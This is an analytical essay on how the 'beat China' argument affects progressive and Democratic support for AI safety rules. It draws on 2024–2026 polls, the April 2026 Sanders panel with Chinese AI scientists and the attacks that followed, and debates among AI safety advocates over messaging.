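In March 2026, Way to Win, a progressive donor network, polled 1,282 likely voters in Arizona, Georgia, Mississippi, Nevada, North Carolina and Texas on two AI messages, one of which mentioned China. Salon's *Centrism is losing popularity, new data shows. Will Democrats listen?* describes both. The centrist message called for working with technology companies on AI that protects consumers, but without holding America back in its race with China. The populist message called for "strong federal regulation of AI" so that it would benefit everyone, not only the billionaires who own AI companies.

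The pollsters compared populist and centrist messages on six topics among unmotivated Democrats, independents, people who dislike both parties, and people who might vote either way. The populist message won 16 of the 24 comparisons, but AI was one of its weaker topics. According to Salon, unmotivated Democrats preferred the populist message on AI, while most of the other groups preferred the centrist one. News reports on the poll don't include percentages for the AI messages, so it's unclear how large the margins were.

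The New Republic's *The Populist Message That's Resonating in Key Battleground States* contradicts this, reporting that populist messages were the most popular on AI and on crime. Both accounts could be right if the whole sample was more populist than the four target groups. But on jobs, Campaigns & Elections' *Can Populism Reverse Democrats' Fortunes in the Sunbelt?* reports that the target groups preferred the populist message, while the whole sample of voters across the six states mostly preferred the conventional Democratic one. Salon also describes an argument about immigration and government spending as centrist Democratic, while Campaigns & Elections calls it traditionally Republican. Until Way to Win publishes the AI results by group, both accounts deserve some doubt.

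Even if Salon is right, the test doesn't show how people reacted to the China argument. The messages also differed over whether to work with technology companies or regulate them, and only one blamed billionaires. An unmotivated Democrat may have chosen the populist message because it blamed billionaires, and an independent may have chosen the other because partnership sounded more reasonable than federal control. Unmotivated Democrats also aren't necessarily progressive.

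Way to Win, the poll's sponsor, had no reason to want a centrist message to win on AI, which makes the AI result a little more believable. The group presented the poll to Democratic Party committee staff to promote populism, according to NOTUS's *A Progressive Donor Group Wants Democrats to Go Hard at Economic Populism*.

### Losing interest and losing support

No published experiment appears to have measured whether hearing the China argument makes progressives less likely to support an AI rule. A Democrat can prefer a message about billionaires and still support AI rules.

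The nearest is an older experiment from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all the respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

- The first said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior national security official.
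- The second said that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

All participants then said whether they agreed that America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards. The article about staying ahead did little to change either answer. The Musk article lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, but the Hawking article, which carried the same warning, had no clear effect, so the drop may be partly due to Musk himself or to chance.

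In the experiment GovAI reports, a nationalist message did not noticeably reduce support for cooperation on safety, which is mildly reassuring for people who use the China argument. But everyone in the experiment had already read about an arms race with China, so there was no comparison group that hadn't. GovAI reports the effects for the public as a whole, so a gain among conservatives could hide a loss among progressives. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and respondents weren't asked about rules for American companies.

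The 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project points to a different risk, that progressives will accept the argument for racing China. At the start, 67% of the people it calls the Left Minority wanted to limit rapid AI development. But 42% of them thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater danger than rapid development at home, almost the same as the 43% in the conservative-leaning New Majority. After considering the Chinese threat, people outside the New Majority also shifted toward faster AI. Some left-leaning voters may have recoiled from the question, but more seem to have been persuaded, which is worse for advocates who want AI to slow down.

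Many Democrats also accept the argument for denying China AI. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll shared with TIME, 59% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Fewer Democrats supported the broader limits in the institute's January 2026 poll, which mentioned the costs to American companies. Like many Republicans, Democrats are therefore willing to deny China AI, but not at any cost to American companies.

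So many progressives support AI rules that a message about China would have to be extremely off-putting to turn most of them against the rules. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that 82% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans favored an international treaty to ban AI weapons that fire without a direct human command. Such a treaty would achieve little unless countries such as China joined.

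Republicans can be indifferent to China messages too. Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) describes a July survey in which 1,017 registered voters compared nine arguments for building data centers, two at a time. The argument about jobs won 65% of its matchups. The three national security arguments finished last, and one of them, which the center calls the "China storage argument", had a negative net score in every subgroup, including Republicans. Voters may respond differently to messages about AI safety than to messages about local data centers, but progressives who are indifferent to a China message may be reacting much as conservatives would.

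### Sanders and the Chinese scientists

Progressive politicians have to worry about both whether they like a message and how their opponents will use it. On April 29, 2026, Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on AI's threat to humanity's survival. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), the panel lasted about 75 minutes, was streamed live and included Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Two Chinese experts joined online: Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

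Sanders said the richest and most powerful people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He warned that continued competition between the United States and China could cause humanity to lose control of AI, and called for cooperation and dialogue. Krueger compared creating superintelligence to "summoning an alien species" and thought AI companies could do so within five years. Xue complained that the international community had been "not very effective" in dealing with AI's dangers, from job losses to extinction, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

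Critics began attacking Sanders before anyone had spoken at the event. Fox News reported that he was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to" Chinese AI governance officials. It noted that the Chinese Communist Party funds Tsinghua University and that Xue chairs a committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry. In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll wrote that Sanders was working with people closely linked to the party. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Transformer reports that Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centers.

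Reporters can fairly mention Xue's position. It also made his presence useful, because an agreement with China would need the support of people its government listens to. The attackers treated contact with such people as disloyal, a standard that would rule out almost any serious preparation for a treaty.

Within about a week, American and Chinese officials were considering formal talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cites. Sanders welcomed the news in a May 11 statement, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He wanted scientists from both countries to share technical information and develop "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, which was a step toward what he had proposed.

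That month, Sanders planned a quieter event, a private briefing for senators of both parties. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the speakers as Tegmark, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. None of them works for a Chinese institution. The attacks may have had nothing to do with these choices, since a private meeting also suits Republicans who would rather not appear on a stage with Sanders.

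Hostile talk about China didn't drive Sanders away from AI safety, but it gave his opponents an easy way to discredit an event about the danger that worries safety advocates most. Advocates who portray every Chinese institution as an arm of the Communist Party make that attack more convincing, even if they never use it against Sanders.

### Democrats who want to beat China

When Sanders held the panel, he was the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the risk, according to Responsible Statecraft. Many Democrats closer to the party's center talk about China much as Republicans do. Gregory Meeks of New York, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing in January 2026 that there seemed to be "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race". Mollenkamp reports in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*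 that Meeks then accused the Trump administration of giving up America's advantages by using export controls as leverage in tariff talks. Meeks was promoting his own bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China.

Meeks used the race argument to support a denial policy. That helps advocates of chip controls, but his reasoning wouldn't necessarily lead him to support mandatory testing of American models. Following Third Way's advice to be "consistently tough on China" wouldn't necessarily lead Democrats to support testing either. Sagatelova and Guha report that the most effective foreign policy messages in Third Way's focus groups connected American strength with economic security, manufacturing and technological leadership. Technological leadership is one of the main things opponents of AI rules say they are protecting.

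Democrats disagree more openly about the technology industry. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) describes a choice between a populist message about workers, billionaires and data centers, and a friendlier approach to innovation. Advocacy groups criticized House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries because they thought the heads of his new AI commission were too close to big technology companies. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) reports that by August, the party's AI proposals came mostly from its left wing and had not caught on with other Democrats.

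If a China message loses some progressive politicians, it may still help with the larger number of Democrats who already use that argument. But the progressives include the lawmakers most willing to restrain AI companies, while a Democrat who likes the China message may support only chip controls. Advocates who want testing or limits on superintelligence would be worse off if they gained the second group's support but lost the first's.

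Advocates still have time to avoid tying AI safety to one party. Mollenkamp reports that in an NBC News poll from February and March 2026, 33% of registered voters said neither party would handle AI well, while 20% favored Republicans and 19% favored Democrats. Even some Republicans have tired of the slogan about winning the AI race with China. Blake Moore of Utah said at a hearing that such talk had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it.

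### AI ethics researchers

The China argument is a weaker explanation for the distance between AI ethics researchers and AI safety advocates. AI Now has aimed its complaints about the arms race mainly at technology companies and the military. Many AI ethics researchers also think the emphasis on future catastrophe distracts from harms that AI is already causing. Dropping the China argument wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

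The China argument could still damage progressives' trust in AI safety advocates. One sharply critical article about the people behind Biden's chip controls concluded that the lobby worried about an AI apocalypse deserved closer scrutiny. The article gave readers who saw the controls as the start of a new Cold War a reason to distrust AI safety advocates in general.

No survey appears to have measured how much the China argument affects AI ethics researchers' willingness to work with AI safety groups. The two camps can cooperate on particular rules without agreeing about extinction risk, since both want companies to disclose more about their systems and accept outside checks. The China argument is most likely to hinder cooperation when advocates add it to a bill that AI ethics researchers would otherwise support, particularly if the bill also funds the military.

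### Advocates argue among themselves

The AI safety movement has its own critics of the China argument, not all of them progressives. In 2023, an AI safety researcher complained to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, about how its newsletter covered competition over chips. The newsletter had described "China" as smuggling chips, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in a domestic industry. The researcher objected that different companies and officials had done these things for different reasons, and that treating them as one actor with one plan encourages us-versus-them thinking.

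Another participant agreed that people concerned about AI too quickly assume a conflict between countries, but thought that the researcher had underestimated how much governments influence AI. The US and Chinese governments do so through subsidies, export controls and military demand, so it is often accurate to say that a country's government is competing. A writer can meet the objection by naming the company or ministry that acted, which would also reduce the risk of spreading suspicion to people with no connection to it.

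The argument grew sharper after a commission that advises Congress called for a huge national program to build AGI. People on effective altruism forums disagreed about whether their movement was partly responsible. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and their donors have funded much of AI safety. Some said many of the movement's policy staff had become hawkish on China, though they acknowledged relying partly on rumor. Others pointed out that several of those staff had worked at a Georgetown center whose researchers spent years debunking exaggerated claims about China's AI progress.

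Export controls were the hardest case. One side saw them as plainly hawkish because their purpose was to keep China behind. The other side thought that slowing China without speeding up America might ease the pressure to race. One participant suggested that people who went to work in Washington picked up hawkish views there because it's hard to be taken seriously when telling officials that AI will be enormously powerful but that America needn't hurry to beat China to it. If that's right, advocates use the China argument partly to be taken seriously by the people around them, and so may overestimate how well it works.

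*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, discusses the risk of losing either party's support. It compares an AI safety advocate to an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, which makes people begin to doubt the asteroid. It argues that advocates should engage in the politics their goals require, such as controls on computing power, export rules and treaties, and keep quiet about other political issues. It also warns that "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing, and that both sides have noticed.

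By that standard, an advocate could argue for chip controls or a treaty with Beijing but would leave out Taiwan, Chinese repression and the trade deficit. This would lose little support, since Third Way found that voters rank Taiwan and human rights near the bottom of their concerns about China.

One reader of the essay argued that advocates' aversion to the left had been a mistake, because people with a left-wing suspicion of commercial motives would have been less willing to join AI companies. The same reader thought that "beat China" had done more to promote an arms race than to promote safety. The essay's author replied that many on the left are awkward allies for people who expect AI to transform the world, because they think it doesn't work. The author named Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as evidence that the right could be reached. These Republicans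 have criticized AI mainly for reasons other than China.

### Different messages for different audiences

Some advocates would solve the problem by giving each audience its own reason to care about AI safety. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* recommends this, along with recruiting champions in both parties, and cites climate change as a warning. Environmentalists appealed to people's concern for their children and the planet, but companies that stood to lose money still managed to portray climate policy as a left-wing cause. A universal message may not be enough to keep AI safety out of partisan politics.

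It is not dishonest to choose which true reason to mention first. Lawmakers often build coalitions of people who support the same law for different reasons. A conservative may want to stop China from stealing a model's weights, a progressive may want a company to answer for the harm its model does, and both can vote for a law that makes the company secure its systems. In the Engagious dial tests, liberals and conservatives responded to different warnings about catastrophic AI but could support some of the same rules.

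Both audiences will hear both messages, though, because reporters and opponents can compare an ad in Nebraska with a speech in Vermont. That does little harm if the messages are compatible. An advocate can tell conservatives that Nvidia shouldn't sell its best chips to the Chinese military and tell progressives that Nvidia shouldn't put profits above public safety. Each audience could hear the other message without feeling deceived, and most Democrats already support a ban on selling sensitive technology to China.

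People also tolerate more tension between messages than advocates might expect. In the GovAI experiment, answers on investing in military AI and on cooperating with China were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), and 29% of those who favored cooperation also wanted more military investment. Each statement mentioned a cost to the other goal, so these respondents had at least been told about the conflict.

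An advocate who tells conservatives that America must beat China to superintelligence can't credibly tell progressives that nobody should build it. Nor can an advocate credibly tell one group that Beijing will break any agreement while asking the other to support a treaty. Advocates could instead tell both groups that they want a treaty with strict inspections because they don't trust Beijing. Both sides would find this message less exciting, but an opponent would gain nothing by playing one group a recording of what the other was told.
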